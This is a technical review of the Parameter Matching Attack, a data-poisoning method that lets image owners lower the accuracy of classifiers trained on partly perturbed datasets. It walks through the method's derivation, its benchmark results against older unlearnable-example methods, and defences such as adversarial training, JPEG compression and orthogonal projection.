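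Zhe and Sakuma say the division is needed because parameters change less and less as training goes on. Without it, the distances late in training would be tiny and hardly affect the perturbations. In the revised algorithm, however, the division makes no difference. The destination's move doesn't depend on the perturbations, so dividing by its length multiplies every pixel's gradient by the same positive number, and step 6 uses only the gradient's sign.

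### From parameters back to pixels

The distance depends on the pixels only through the step that the simulated model has just taken. The program therefore has to differentiate through a training step, which means working out how a change in a pixel would have changed the gradient that moved the parameters. Let $v=\theta_{t+1}-\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}$ be the gap between the models. By the chain rule,

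$$\nabla_{\delta}\,d=-\frac{2\eta}{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta^{\text{des}}_t\|^2}\ \nabla_{\delta}\Big[v\cdot\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}\big(F'(x+\delta;\theta_t),\,y\big)\Big],$$

with $v$ held fixed on the right. The bracket is a single number, the inner product of the gap with the gradient of the perturbed images. The program differentiates this number with respect to every pixel value, so it never has to store the enormous table of how each pixel affects each parameter.

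In a toy example, the training set is one picture with one pixel, $x=0.5$, and the model predicts a number, $\theta x$, whose correct value is 2.5. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-2.5)^2$, the gradient is $(\theta x-2.5)\,x$. At $\theta=1$ the gradient is $-1$, so a step with $\eta=0.1$ moves $\theta$ to 1.1. The destination is again 0.8, so the distance is 2.25.

Around this point, raising the pixel slightly raises the new parameter by 0.15 times as much, which is the wrong direction, so the program darkens the pixel. If it lowers the pixel by 0.1, or about 25/255, the gradient becomes $-0.84$, the parameter lands at 1.084, and the distance falls to about 2.02. To bring the parameter to 0.9, the pixel would have to be about $-0.35$, which no image file can store. The perturbation helps, but the size limit keeps its effect small in one training step. Many small effects can add up, though,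 because a real picture has thousands of pixel values and the owner has thousands of pictures.

The update in step 6 is

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta-\beta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,d)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ cuts every change back to at most $\epsilon$. Suppose a red value of 240 already carries a change of $+24$, the limit is 25, and the step size is 2. If the sign calls for a brighter pixel, the change would become $+26$, and the program cuts it to $+25$. The result would be 265, above the maximum of 255, so the program clips it, and the final change is $+15$.

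The published pseudocode doesn't make clear whether to recompute the simulated model's step after each pixel update. It lists the computation only once, before the loop over updates. If the program followed this literally, the sign would be the same each time, and several small updates would amount to one large one. The researchers' program presumably recomputes the step after every update, as other attacks with repeated pixel updates do.

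### A shared start or separate paths

In the 2024 version, both models take each step from the same parameters. The program trains the simulated model for one step, works out where a step with wrong labels would have led from the same place, and compares the two results. The destination never develops any further, because the next comparison starts again from the simulated model. If $\theta'_{t+1}$ is the result of the step with wrong labels, the gap is

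$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta'_{t+1}=-\eta\Big[\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}\big(F'(x+\delta;\theta_t),\,y\big)-\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}\big(F'(x;\theta_t),\,g(y)\big)\Big].$$

The clean images cancel out of the gap, since both steps use the same clean batch at the same parameters, but they still help determine $\theta_t$ and affect the divisor. The goal in this version is therefore for each batch of perturbed images to produce the same gradient as its mislabelled counterpart. The divisor is the length of the simulated model's own move, which depends on the perturbations, so the program can also lower the distance slightly by making that move longer.

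In the revised version, the destination model follows its own training path. The gap between the models then includes all the differences they have accumulated, including those caused by their different reactions to the clean images, and the perturbations have to counteract all of them. This is closer to the stated goal of arriving at a particular bad model, but it works only if the models start close together. Two networks with different random starting parameters are so far apart that no perturbation of one batch could noticeably narrow the gap. The pseudocode initialises both models without specifying that they start with the same values, but they almost certainly should.

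### What the owner knows about the clean images

The algorithm needs clean images to train both models. In the full-knowledge setting, it uses the exploiter's own clean images. Zhe and Sakuma treat this as a step toward the sampling-oracle setting, where the poisoner has only other images from the same distribution. Both settings use the same algorithm with different clean images.

The experiments simulate both settings by splitting a benchmark dataset. The full-knowledge setting requires two parts, one to perturb and one to leave clean. If 80% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, these parts contain 40,000 and 10,000 images.

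The sampling oracle setting requires a third part of the data for the owner's stand-ins. She doesn't know how many clean images the exploiter has, so Zhe and Sakuma give her as many stand-ins as images to perturb. If they divided all 50,000 images this way, with perturbed images making up 80% of the exploiter's training set, the owner would perturb about 22,200 images and hold another 22,200 as stand-ins, leaving about 5,600 clean images for the exploiter. His training set would have about 27,800 images, little more than half as many as under full knowledge. The clean-subset baseline and any comparison between the settings must account for this smaller training set.

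The owner's simulation also assumes that half the data is perturbed, whatever the real share is. The two settings nevertheless gave similar accuracies. In the 2024 version, this is partly because the clean images cancel out of the gap. It also helps that the stand-ins come from the same benchmark as the exploiter's images.

### What the method takes from dataset distillation

The attack takes its distance, and the idea of adjusting pixels to control a model's parameters, from dataset distillation, which has the opposite aim. Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images that train a model almost as well. In *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022) made one image per class for CIFAR-10, and a network trained on only those ten images reached 46.3% accuracy.

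The program first trains many "expert" networks on the real data and saves their parameters after every epoch. To improve the synthetic images, it picks a random moment in one expert's training, copies the expert's parameters at that moment into a student network, and trains the student for a few steps on the synthetic images. It then compares the student's parameters with those the same expert reached after many more steps, using the normalised squared distance that Zhe and Sakuma adopted. Finally, it differentiates this distance back through all the student's steps to update the pixels. The program limits how late the starting moment can be, because experts change little near the end of training.

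Cazenavette and colleagues update the pixels by an amount that depends on the size of the gradient, so normalising the distance does affect their method. They add that the normalisation helps balance layers whose parameters differ in scale.

The owner's task is harder in one respect, since she has to stay close to her own photographs. Her algorithm, the Parameter Matching Attack, also differentiates through only one training step at a time. This saves a lot of memory, which matters with tens of thousands of images to perturb, but it risks letting small errors build up when a network trains on the images for many steps. Cazenavette and colleagues had criticised earlier distillation methods that aligned single gradient steps for the same reason, and *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, describes trajectory matching as an advance on those methods. The 2024 version of the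 attack, with its shared starting point, is essentially a form of this older gradient matching.

The attack also follows a single pair of models from start to finish, while the distillation method uses many experts and returns to different points in their training. A perturbation that the program last adjusted near the end of its run may suit a nearly finished model better than a new one, but the exploiter's model trains on the final perturbations from its first step. It also starts from different random parameters. The survey mentions a later distillation method that favours flat training paths to make the result less sensitive to such deviations, and an owner could perhaps do the same.

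If the exploiter uses a different architecture, his network doesn't have the same number of parameters as the destination, so the distance between them is undefined. The perturbations still lowered the accuracy of four larger networks, and the drop was most often largest when the owner had used the small three-layer surrogate. Zhe and Sakuma suspect that a model with fewer parameters is easier to steer. But closeness to a particular set of parameters can't explain the drop in the larger networks. More likely, the perturbed images act somewhat like mislabelled ones in many networks. One could test this by comparing the gradients of perturbed and mislabelled images inside the exploiter's network, as Liu and colleagues did for clean and perturbed images.

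## How much accuracy the Parameter Matching Attack removes

Zhe and Sakuma tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (street-level photographs of house-number digits) and about 26,000 ImageNet images, a fifth of those in 100 classes. The owner's surrogate was a small three-layer convolutional network. The exploiter trained the same kind of network on SVHN and a ResNet-18 on the other three datasets, always for 100 epochs with the Adam optimiser. The reported accuracies are averages over ten runs, and the paper gives no measure of how much the runs varied.

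The next table gives the exploiter's accuracy when the perturbation size is 25/255 and the owner doesn't know his clean images.

| Dataset | All data clean | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.1% | 89.2% | 82.7% | 71.0% | 65.7% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 71.5% | 61.0% | 43.8% | 36.4% | 9.4% |
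| ImageNet subset | 62.1% | 56.8% | 50.6% | 42.3% | 37.3% | 23.7% |

On CIFAR-10, poisoning 40% of the images lowers accuracy by 22 points, and raising the share to 80% lowers it by only another 12. Going from 80% to 100% removes another 41 points. The older methods also removed the most accuracy over this last fifth of the images.

When the owner did know the exploiter's clean images, accuracy at 40%, 60% and 80% was within about three points of these figures on every dataset. Zhe and Sakuma conclude that the attack works well without that knowledge. But when the owner's stand-ins come from the same dataset, the exploiter has only about 5,600 clean CIFAR-10 images at a share of 80%, instead of 10,000. An equally strong attack should then lower his accuracy further, yet it was slightly higher, at 60.2% instead of 57.8%. Not knowing his images probably weakens the attack by a few points, but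 this is hard to see in the results because he also has less clean data.

The attack also falls well short of its target. In the 2024 version, Zhe and Sakuma treat the destination model's accuracy as an approximate lower bound on the accuracy the attack can reach. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 training data perturbed, the destination model scored 2.4% and the exploiter's model 58.7%, so the attack achieved less than two-fifths of the intended drop. The revised version, which uses random wrong labels and a separate path for the destination, mainly improved the results at lower shares of perturbed data. At 40%, the exploiter's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.8% in the 2024 version to 72.0% in the revised one, while at 80% it rose slightly, from 58.7% to 60.2%.

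### Comparison with seven older methods

Zhe and Sakuma gave six of the older methods the same perturbation size limit of 25/255. The exception is CUDA, whose filters don't allow direct control of perturbation size. The results for CIFAR-10 are as follows.

| Perturbation | 40% poisoned | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 91.9% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 19.2% |
| Robust error-minimising | 93.5% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 21.8% |
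| Deep Confuse | 92.9% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 14.8% |
| Targeted adversarial | 91.9% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 8.2% |
| Synthetic | 92.8% | 91.4% | 88.1% | 19.1% |
| Autoregressive | 93.2% | 91.8% | 88.4% | 11.8% |
| CUDA | 92.7% | 91.6% | 88.6% | 18.5% |
| Parameter matching, clean data unknown | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 19.4% |
| Parameter matching, clean data known | 71.5% | 63.8% | 57.8% | 14.8% |

Parameter matching removes much more accuracy than the other methods whenever only part of the training data is perturbed, but it has no advantage when all of it is. With the clean data unknown, it beat only robust error-minimising noise on fully perturbed CIFAR-10 and only Deep Confuse on SVHN. An owner who is sure that the exploiter has no clean images would do better with an older method, which also needs a smaller perturbation.

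Some of the accuracies reported for the older methods look too high. With robust error-minimising noise at a share of 80%, the exploiter's model scored 93.8%, almost as much as with entirely clean data. With the same method and share, Liu and colleagues got 79.80%, and *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.29%. (This is a different Huang from the one who introduced error-minimising noise.) A score of 93.8% would mean that the network learned nearly as much from 40,000 perturbed images as from clean ones, although a network trained only on such images reached 21.8%. The cause may be that settings tuned for 8/255 don't suit 25/255, or that the mixtures contained more clean data than the stated share implies.

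The lead over the older methods is therefore less certain than the table suggests, though it doesn't disappear. With 80% of the training data perturbed, the lowest accuracy Liu and colleagues found for any method was 79.80%, about 20 points above the results for parameter matching.

### The claim of a drop above 30%

Zhe and Sakuma describe their attack as the first to cause a performance drop of more than 30% when only part of the data is perturbed. They don't say whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. For example, a drop from 62.1% to 37.3% is 24.8 points, or 39.9% of the original accuracy. The next table gives the drop in points, with the relative loss in brackets, for an owner who doesn't know the exploiter's clean images.

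| Dataset | 40% poisoned | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 13.4 (13.9%) | 25.1 (26.1%) | 30.4 (31.6%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.1 (23.5%) | 30.0 (31.9%) | 33.9 (36.0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.4 (21.2%) | 33.6 (43.4%) | 41.0 (53.0%) |
| ImageNet subset | 11.5 (18.5%) | 19.8 (31.9%) | 24.8 (39.9%) |

When 80% of the training data is perturbed, the claim holds on all four datasets if the drop in accuracy is measured as a relative loss, but it fails on the ImageNet subset if the drop is measured in percentage points. At 60%, it holds on three datasets as a relative loss but only on CIFAR-100 in percentage points, since the drop on CIFAR-10 is exactly 30.0. At 40%, the share that Zhe and Sakuma call sufficient, it doesn't hold on any dataset by either measure.

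Zhe and Sakuma also write that their method lowers accuracy by at least 20%, 15% and 10% more than other methods when 80%, 60% and 40% of the data is perturbed. In percentage points, this is wrong for the ImageNet subset, where the lead over CUDA was 16.5, 13.2 and 8.5 points even with the clean data known. All the leads are large enough as fractions of the clean accuracy, so they may have meant relative losses throughout.

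### What the exploiter could have got without the owner's images

All these drops are relative to a model trained on the full clean dataset. The main table has no baseline trained on the clean subset alone, so it can't show whether the exploiter would have been better off without the owner's images. For CIFAR-10, baselines from other papers are a rough substitute, but those papers used other training set-ups, mostly plain gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, and their baselines vary a lot.

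The comparison is simplest when the owner knows the clean data, because the dataset is then split into only two parts. When 80% of the data is perturbed, the exploiter has 10,000 clean images. In five other papers, a ResNet-18 trained on that many clean images reached between 77.4% (Huang, Styborski and colleagues) and 87.9% (Fowl and colleagues) accuracy. The exploiter's model scored 57.8% under parameter matching, so by this comparison the attack removed 20 to 30 points. When 40% of the data was perturbed, the exploiter's model scored 71.5%, while Huang, Styborski and colleagues got 91.74% from the clean 60% alone.

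When the owner doesn't know the clean data, the three-way split makes the baseline lower. If the experiment used all 50,000 images, the exploiter's training set would have looked like this:

| Poisoned share | Perturbed images | Clean images | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,300 | 33,300 | 41,700 |
| 40% | 14,300 | 21,400 | 35,700 |
| 60% | 18,750 | 12,500 | 31,250 |
| 80% | 22,200 | 5,600 | 27,800 |

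Models trained on 5,000 clean images have scored from 68.8% to 82.6%. Accuracy after parameter matching was 60.2%, more than eight points below the lowest of those scores. No older method did comparable harm at this share in earlier CIFAR-10 tests, where the largest drop was Sandoval-Segura's, at about five points. If the figures hold up, the attack meets the stricter of the two aims on CIFAR-10, and an exploiter who can tell which images are perturbed would do better to delete them.

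The other datasets are harder to judge. SVHN is an easy task, so a few thousand clean digits would probably give a model well above 65.7%. On the ImageNet subset, an exploiter facing an 80% share has about 50 clean pictures per class if the clean data is known, and about 30 if it is unknown. Small training sets lower accuracy a lot when there are many classes. In Fowl's experiments on full ImageNet, training on a clean fifth of the data reached 53.48%, about 13 points below training on all of it, even with around 250 pictures per class. The missing data alone could therefore explain most or all of the subset's 25-point drop. CIFAR-100 has the same problem at high shares, with about 56 clean images per class at 80%.

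The older methods' results on the ImageNet subset suggest the opposite. Models trained on their data with 80% of the images perturbed reached between 56.3% and 61.8% accuracy. If the models learned almost nothing from the perturbed images, as most other experiments suggest, then training on the clean images alone must give nearly the same accuracy, and parameter matching did serious damage. But it would be surprising if a model lost so little accuracy when four-fifths of an already small dataset became useless. Training one more model for each share, on only the clean images, would show how much accuracy parameter matching removes.

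### How large the perturbation has to be

The attack depends heavily on the perturbation size. These are the results for CIFAR-10, again with the clean data unknown.

| Perturbation size | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

At 8/255, the usual limit, the attack fails, and the perturbed images must have been nearly as useful to the exploiter as clean ones. With 80% of the images perturbed, the exploiter's model scored 90.9%, far above the 68.8% to 82.6% that other researchers got from 5,000 clean images. The whole training set contained about 27,800 images, and the score was close to the 92.48% that Fowl and colleagues got from 25,000 clean ones. Most of the older methods would better protect an owner limited to 8/255, because the model learns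 little from their perturbed images.

At 16/255 and the same share, accuracy was 78.0%, which is within the range of the clean-only baselines. The images were roughly useless to the exploiter but did not clearly harm him. Accuracy fell below the whole range only at 25/255. The other datasets followed a similar pattern, but they had no usable baselines. On CIFAR-100, accuracy at a share of 80% was 73.6% at 8/255, 57.6% at 16/255 and 36.4% at 25/255.

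When all the training data is perturbed, the size of the perturbation has little effect on accuracy. Cai and colleagues raised the limit for their method from 2/255 to 32/255 on a fully perturbed CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell only from 11.00% to 8.53%. A faint shortcut is enough when nothing else in the training set contradicts it. An owner who wants to imitate the effect of wrong labels has to change the network's inputs much more.

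The perturbations are probably visible at 25/255, although Zhe and Sakuma call them imperceptible at all three sizes. That size allows almost ten times as much squared error per pixel value as 8/255, and the attack is likely to use much of that allowance because each update moves every value by a fixed step, however small its gradient. Cai and colleagues report "noticeable visual degradation" at the larger sizes they tested. Their two largest were 16/255 and 32/255.

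Whether the change is acceptable depends on the picture. Few viewers would mind some grain on a thumbnail of a market stall or a house number for a map service, but a portrait photographer selling prints probably would. Image-quality scores would make the trade-off easier to compare between methods. Huang, Styborski and colleagues measured structural similarity, which equals 1 when two images are identical, and found that CUDA scored only 0.561. They consider its blurring often unacceptable for artwork. Measuring structural similarity for parameter matching, and testing whether people can pick out the altered photographs, would be more informative than the size limit.

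In the 2024 version, Zhe and Sakuma listed the large perturbation as a limitation and hoped to remove it in later work. In the revised version, they kept the same perturbation size and attributed it to the difficulty of partial attacks.

### Other network architectures

Zhe and Sakuma also tried three surrogates against four larger networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 25/255 and the clean data unknown. Each cell below gives accuracy with 40% and 80% of the training data perturbed.

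| Exploiter's network | Clean accuracy | Small network as surrogate | ResNet-18 as surrogate | VGG11 as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.1% | 72.0% / 60.2% | 74.4% / 62.0% | 73.9% / 65.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 76.9% / 62.6% | 72.5% / 67.8% | 74.6% / 73.6% |
| VGG16 | 90.8% | 70.9% / 54.8% | 69.4% / 62.3% | 68.8% / 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.2% | 68.7% / 55.5% | 78.3% / 68.6% | 80.1% / 70.2% |

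Every combination lowered accuracy by at least 15 points. The small surrogate gave the lowest accuracy in nine of the twelve comparisons (counting those at a share of 60%), and at 80% it did so against all four networks. It beat a ResNet-18 surrogate even when the exploiter also trained a ResNet-18. Matching the exploiter's architecture exactly therefore seems to matter less than having a surrogate that is easy to steer.

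This helps the owner, since a small network also takes the least compute to train. The revised algorithm also transfers much better than the first. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and 80% of the training data perturbed, a DenseNet-121 reached 84.7% accuracy under the 2024 version and 68.6% under the revision.

Perturbing a larger share of the data didn't always do more damage. With VGG11 as the surrogate, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 73.6% when the share increased from 60% to 80%, although the exploiter had fewer clean images. Even averages of ten runs can apparently be off by a few points. All four of the exploiter's networks are convolutional and trained from scratch, so the results are weak evidence about vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

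### Is a 40% share a practical limit?

Zhe and Sakuma say the attack needs a poisoned share of at least 40%, because the damage at 20% is too small. They argue that this isn't a serious restriction, because to push the share below 40%, the exploiter would have to find more clean images than the owner published, and an exploiter who could do that wouldn't need the owner's images.

The arithmetic is right. Someone training a model needs more than 1,500 clean images to dilute every 1,000 perturbed ones. The argument works if the owner has published 10,000 labelled photographs of rare orchids and only a few hundred others exist online, because there are too few clean images to dilute them. It suits the revised paper, whose introduction is about researchers and organisations that release whole datasets.

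It works much less well for the people in the 2024 paper, who posted their own photos on social media. A company that scrapes the whole web collects from thousands of sources, so each of them, except perhaps a very large platform, supplies far less than 40% of the training data, even if the company isn't trying to dilute anyone's pictures. Companies that already have plenty of clean images keep collecting because additional data usually helps, and an owner's objection to being included doesn't depend on whether they need her pictures.

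The floor is also less certain than it sounds. With 20% of the data perturbed at a size of 25/255, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was 88.4%, with about 33,300 clean images in the mixture. Huang, Styborski and colleagues got 91.74% from 30,000 clean images alone, so even a 20% share may have left the exploiter three points worse off than training without the owner's data. Three points can matter in a commercial product, though a difference that small between two laboratories could come from the training set-up. The original argument for the floor also relied on the cyclic relabelling, which the revised version dropped.

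### Replications and later attacks

The Parameter Matching Attack appears to have no published independent replication as of October 2026. The evidence for the large drops below the clean-subset baseline therefore comes from one pair of researchers, who compared their results with baselines they didn't train.

Later papers on partial perturbation have mostly tested other methods. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that no existing method can stop a model from learning from the clean samples, but they did not include parameter matching in their comparison. They limited most of their perturbations to 8/255, where parameter matching also fails, so their results don't conflict with those for parameter matching. But if the parameter matching results at 25/255 are right, their claim about all existing methods is too broad.

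Imperfect Restoration Poisoning, a method by Huang, Styborski and colleagues, blurs all images of a class with the same random filter, as CUDA does, and then applies a second filter that undoes most of the blur, leaving traces that identify the class. With all of CIFAR-10 perturbed, accuracy was 10.39%, but with 80% perturbed it was 85.70%. All eight methods they tested at 80% left accuracy between 85.70% and 88.11%, which is 8 to 11 points above the 77.36% they measured when training on the clean subset alone. They say the mixtures and the clean subsets perform similarly, which is fair when 20% or 40% of the data is perturbed but not at 80%. BAIT, the method in *When Priors Backfire*, lowered accuracy in mixtures slightly more than its competitors did, but far less than the drops reported for parameter matching.

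The attacks by Bouaziz and colleagues and by Engstrom and colleagues need less poisoned data, but someone publishing photographs can't use either. Among attacks open to an owner who can only make limited changes to her own correctly labelled images, parameter matching has the largest reported effect on a partly clean training set.

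## Defences for a partly poisoned dataset

With 80% of the data perturbed by the Parameter Matching Attack, the exploiter's CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to about 60%, but he had trained on everything he collected and taken no precautions. His defences depend on what he knows. Zhe and Sakuma consider an exploiter who suspects nothing but happens to train in a robust way, one who suspects some kind of perturbation, and one who knows that the owner used their attack.

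### Augmentation

An exploiter who suspects nothing may still weaken a perturbation by accident if his augmentation goes beyond the usual crops and flips. Cutout blanks out a random square in each image. CutMix covers the square with a patch from another image and divides the label between the two classes according to area. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels, using a random weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

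$$x'=w\,x_i+(1-w)\,x_j,\qquad y'=w\,y_i+(1-w)\,y_j.$$

If $w$ is 0.7, $x_i$ is a cat and $x_j$ is a truck, the model should give "cat" a probability of 70% and "truck" 30%. A change of +20 to a pixel value in the cat picture shrinks to +14, and 30% of the truck picture's perturbation is added to it.

Cutout, CutMix and Mixup do little against older perturbations that cover the whole training set. Liu and colleagues tested them on PIL and seven older methods, and a ResNet-18 stayed below 30% accuracy with Cutout and with CutMix. Mixup raised accuracy to 48.26% against error-minimising noise, but to no more than 26.41% against the others. The network can apparently still use a fainter or partly covered pattern as a shortcut to the label.

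### Adversarial training

Adversarial training normally serves to make models resist manipulated inputs. During training, the program adds a further perturbation $\zeta_i$ to each image, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible, and the model has to learn to label the image correctly anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\zeta_i\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i+\zeta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

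The exploiter sets the limit $\kappa$. If it is at least as large as the owner's limit $\epsilon$, one of the options for $\zeta_i$ is $-\delta_i$, which turns the image back into the original photograph. The worst case can't have a lower loss than this option, so

$$\max_{\|\zeta_i\|_\infty\le\kappa}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i+\zeta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

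When training lowers the left side, it also caps the loss on clean photographs that the exploiter has never seen.

Liu and colleagues took seven small steps to find each $\zeta_i$, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with every image perturbed.

| Perturbation | $\kappa$ = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 88.31% | 86.41% | 80.59% | 60.15% |
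| Error-minimising | 87.04% | 85.91% | 80.21% | 62.53% |
| Robust error-minimising | 29.01% | 42.84% | 82.67% | 62.88% |
| Targeted adversarial | 80.56% | 83.93% | 77.77% | 60.01% |
| Synthetic | 69.65% | 84.70% | 79.79% | 59.65% |
| Neural tangent | 79.46% | 82.52% | 77.53% | 57.68% |
| Self-ensemble | 80.63% | 74.34% | 72.17% | 63.22% |
| Autoregressive | 71.07% | 73.11% | 71.72% | 64.29% |
| PIL | 78.15% | 83.36% | 79.25% | 58.23% |

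Under adversarial training with a radius of 8/255, most perturbations reduced the exploiter's accuracy by almost nothing beyond the loss from adversarial training itself. Even a radius of 4/255 was enough against most of them, although the inequality gives no guarantee at that radius. Robust error-minimising noise, designed to withstand adversarial training, remained effective at 4/255 but not at 8/255.

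Liu and colleagues still consider PIL successful in practice, because the exploiter needs a lot of computation and doesn't fully recover his accuracy. That is reasonable when he has no clean images. If a fifth of his data is clean, ordinary training on the mixture already gives him 80% to 86% accuracy, so adversarial training would add too little to justify the extra computation.

The Parameter Matching Attack is harder to defend against because its perturbations are larger. To get the guarantee against a perturbation of 25/255, the exploiter would have to set $\kappa$ to 25/255 as well, but at 16/255 even clean data gives only about 60% accuracy. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, prove that perturbations able to survive adversarial training exist whenever the owner's limit is more than four times the exploiter's. If the owner's limit is 25/255, such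 perturbations exist for any exploiter's limit up to about 6/255. The proof doesn't show that any particular attack finds them.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a variant that needs less compute. It uses a small two-layer network instead of the large one to compute the extra perturbations, and combines them with strong augmentation. Their reasoning is that a shortcut is by definition something a simple network can learn, so noise that disrupts a simple network should be enough to spoil the shortcut.

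### Orthogonal projection

The defences so far need no knowledge of any perturbation. Orthogonal projection is for an exploiter who suspects a shortcut. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who had made the autoregressive noise, proposed it in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023). The exploiter trains a linear model on the suspicious images. Its weights form one list of 3,072 numbers per class, and each list is a direction in the space of all possible images. If the shortcut is linear, these directions should contain most of it. The exploiter then subtracts from every image whatever lies along them. If the columns of $Q$ hold the ten directions, adjusted to have length 1 and to be at right angles to each other, the new image is

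$$x'=x-QQ^{\top}x.$$

For an image with two pixels, $(0.5,\,0.5)$, and a single direction, $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the inner product is 0.7, so the program subtracts $0.7\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.42,\,0.56)$ and leaves $(0.08,\,-0.06)$. This removes one of the two available directions, but in a CIFAR-10 image the program removes only ten of 3,072, so most of the picture remains.

The Yu team that used the variational autoencoder tested a version of the defence that adds strong augmentation. With all the training data perturbed, accuracy rose to 82.21% against neural tangent noise but only to 33.81% against robust error-minimising noise. The defence also lowered accuracy on entirely clean data from 94.57% to 86.78%.

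### Results against the Parameter Matching Attack

Zhe and Sakuma tried all of these defences on CIFAR-10 with their own perturbations of size 25/255. In this table, the owner doesn't know the exploiter's clean images.

| Defence | 40% poisoned | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 19.4% |
| Cutout | 70.9% | 63.2% | 58.7% | 20.1% |
| CutMix | 74.2% | 66.8% | 63.5% | 24.3% |
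| Mixup | 75.0% | 66.3% | 67.1% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial training | 74.1% | 69.4% | 63.4% | 44.9% |
| Orthogonal projection | 57.3% | 55.3% | 47.2% | 20.6% |

When 80% of the training data is perturbed, accuracy stays between 47.2% and 67.1% whatever the exploiter does. If the owner knows the clean images, accuracy ranges from 48.9% to 65.4%. Mixup helps most, raising accuracy by about seven points, but even 67.1% is slightly below the lowest baseline that other laboratories report for training on the clean subset alone.

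Mixup's lead at 80% would make sense if the perturbed images act like mislabelled ones, as the attack is designed to make them do. Blending labels makes it harder for a network to memorise any single image's wrong label. If this is the reason, the exploiter might do even better with methods built for datasets with many labelling errors, which Zhe and Sakuma did not test. Some of these methods ignore images whose loss stays high.

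Adversarial training makes a large difference only when all the data is perturbed, and even then it reaches 44.9%, well below the 72% to 83% it achieves at 8/255 against the older methods. The main text doesn't give the value of $\kappa$, but a small value would explain part of the gap.

Orthogonal projection lowers the exploiter's accuracy by 9 to 15 points in the mixtures. It also lowers accuracy by about eight points on clean data, so the result reflects the defence more than the attack, though Zhe and Sakuma take it as proof that the attack is effective against projection. When much of the training set is clean, the linear model probably picks up real features of birds and trucks, which the projection then deletes. When all the training data is perturbed, projection has little effect, so the attack doesn't seem to depend on a linear pattern. An exploiter with a clean test set would notice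 the drop in accuracy and switch the projection off.

### Compression and greyscale

A suspicious exploiter can clean the images before training instead of changing how he trains. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023), Zhuoran Liu (not the Liu behind PIL), Zhao and Larson proposed very simple ways of doing this, including JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale. JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds off the fine ones. At a quality setting of 90 the loss is barely visible, while at 10 the picture looks blocky. Much of a perturbation is fine detail, so compression removes it along with fine detail from the picture itself. Greyscale conversion merges the three colour values of each pixel into one. If the owner raised red by 8 and lowered blue by 8, most of the change cancels out.

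Liu and colleagues tested both in 2026, again on CIFAR-10 with every training image perturbed.

| Perturbation | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG 90 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 91.45% | 88.84% | 90.99% | 87.87% | 83.90% |
| Error-minimising | 24.82% | 89.15% | 25.75% | 55.12% | 80.94% |
| Robust error-minimising | 23.24% | 69.35% | 67.21% | 82.85% | 82.79% |
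| Targeted adversarial | 19.11% | 19.38% | 20.10% | 78.69% | 83.14% |
| Synthetic | 23.92% | 82.79% | 26.17% | 34.72% | 79.34% |
| Neural tangent | 30.22% | 70.55% | 41.57% | 63.48% | 74.64% |
| Self-ensemble | 8.94% | 9.61% | 12.18% | 83.08% | 82.43% |
| Autoregressive | 17.57% | 38.38% | 53.53% | 86.53% | 83.35% |
| PIL | 12.87% | 17.01% | 35.26% | 50.87% | 76.71% |

Greyscale works very well against some perturbations and not at all against others. Its results can also vary for a single method. Against error-minimising noise it gave 89.15% here but 19.50% in the tests by Yu and colleagues, perhaps because the teams used different versions of the noise. Heavy JPEG compression is more dependable, with at least 74.64% against every method. It is least effective against the coarse patches of synthetic noise, which is expected because compression keeps coarse patterns.

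Heavy compression also damages the clean images. An exploiter with only perturbed images will accept 80% accuracy, but one with a mixture may already have more than that.

### Cleaning with a variational autoencoder

Yu and colleagues wanted a method that removes the perturbation and keeps more of the picture. They start from a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder turns an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt image and codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. The second penalty limits how much information the code can carry, so some of the image's information is lost.

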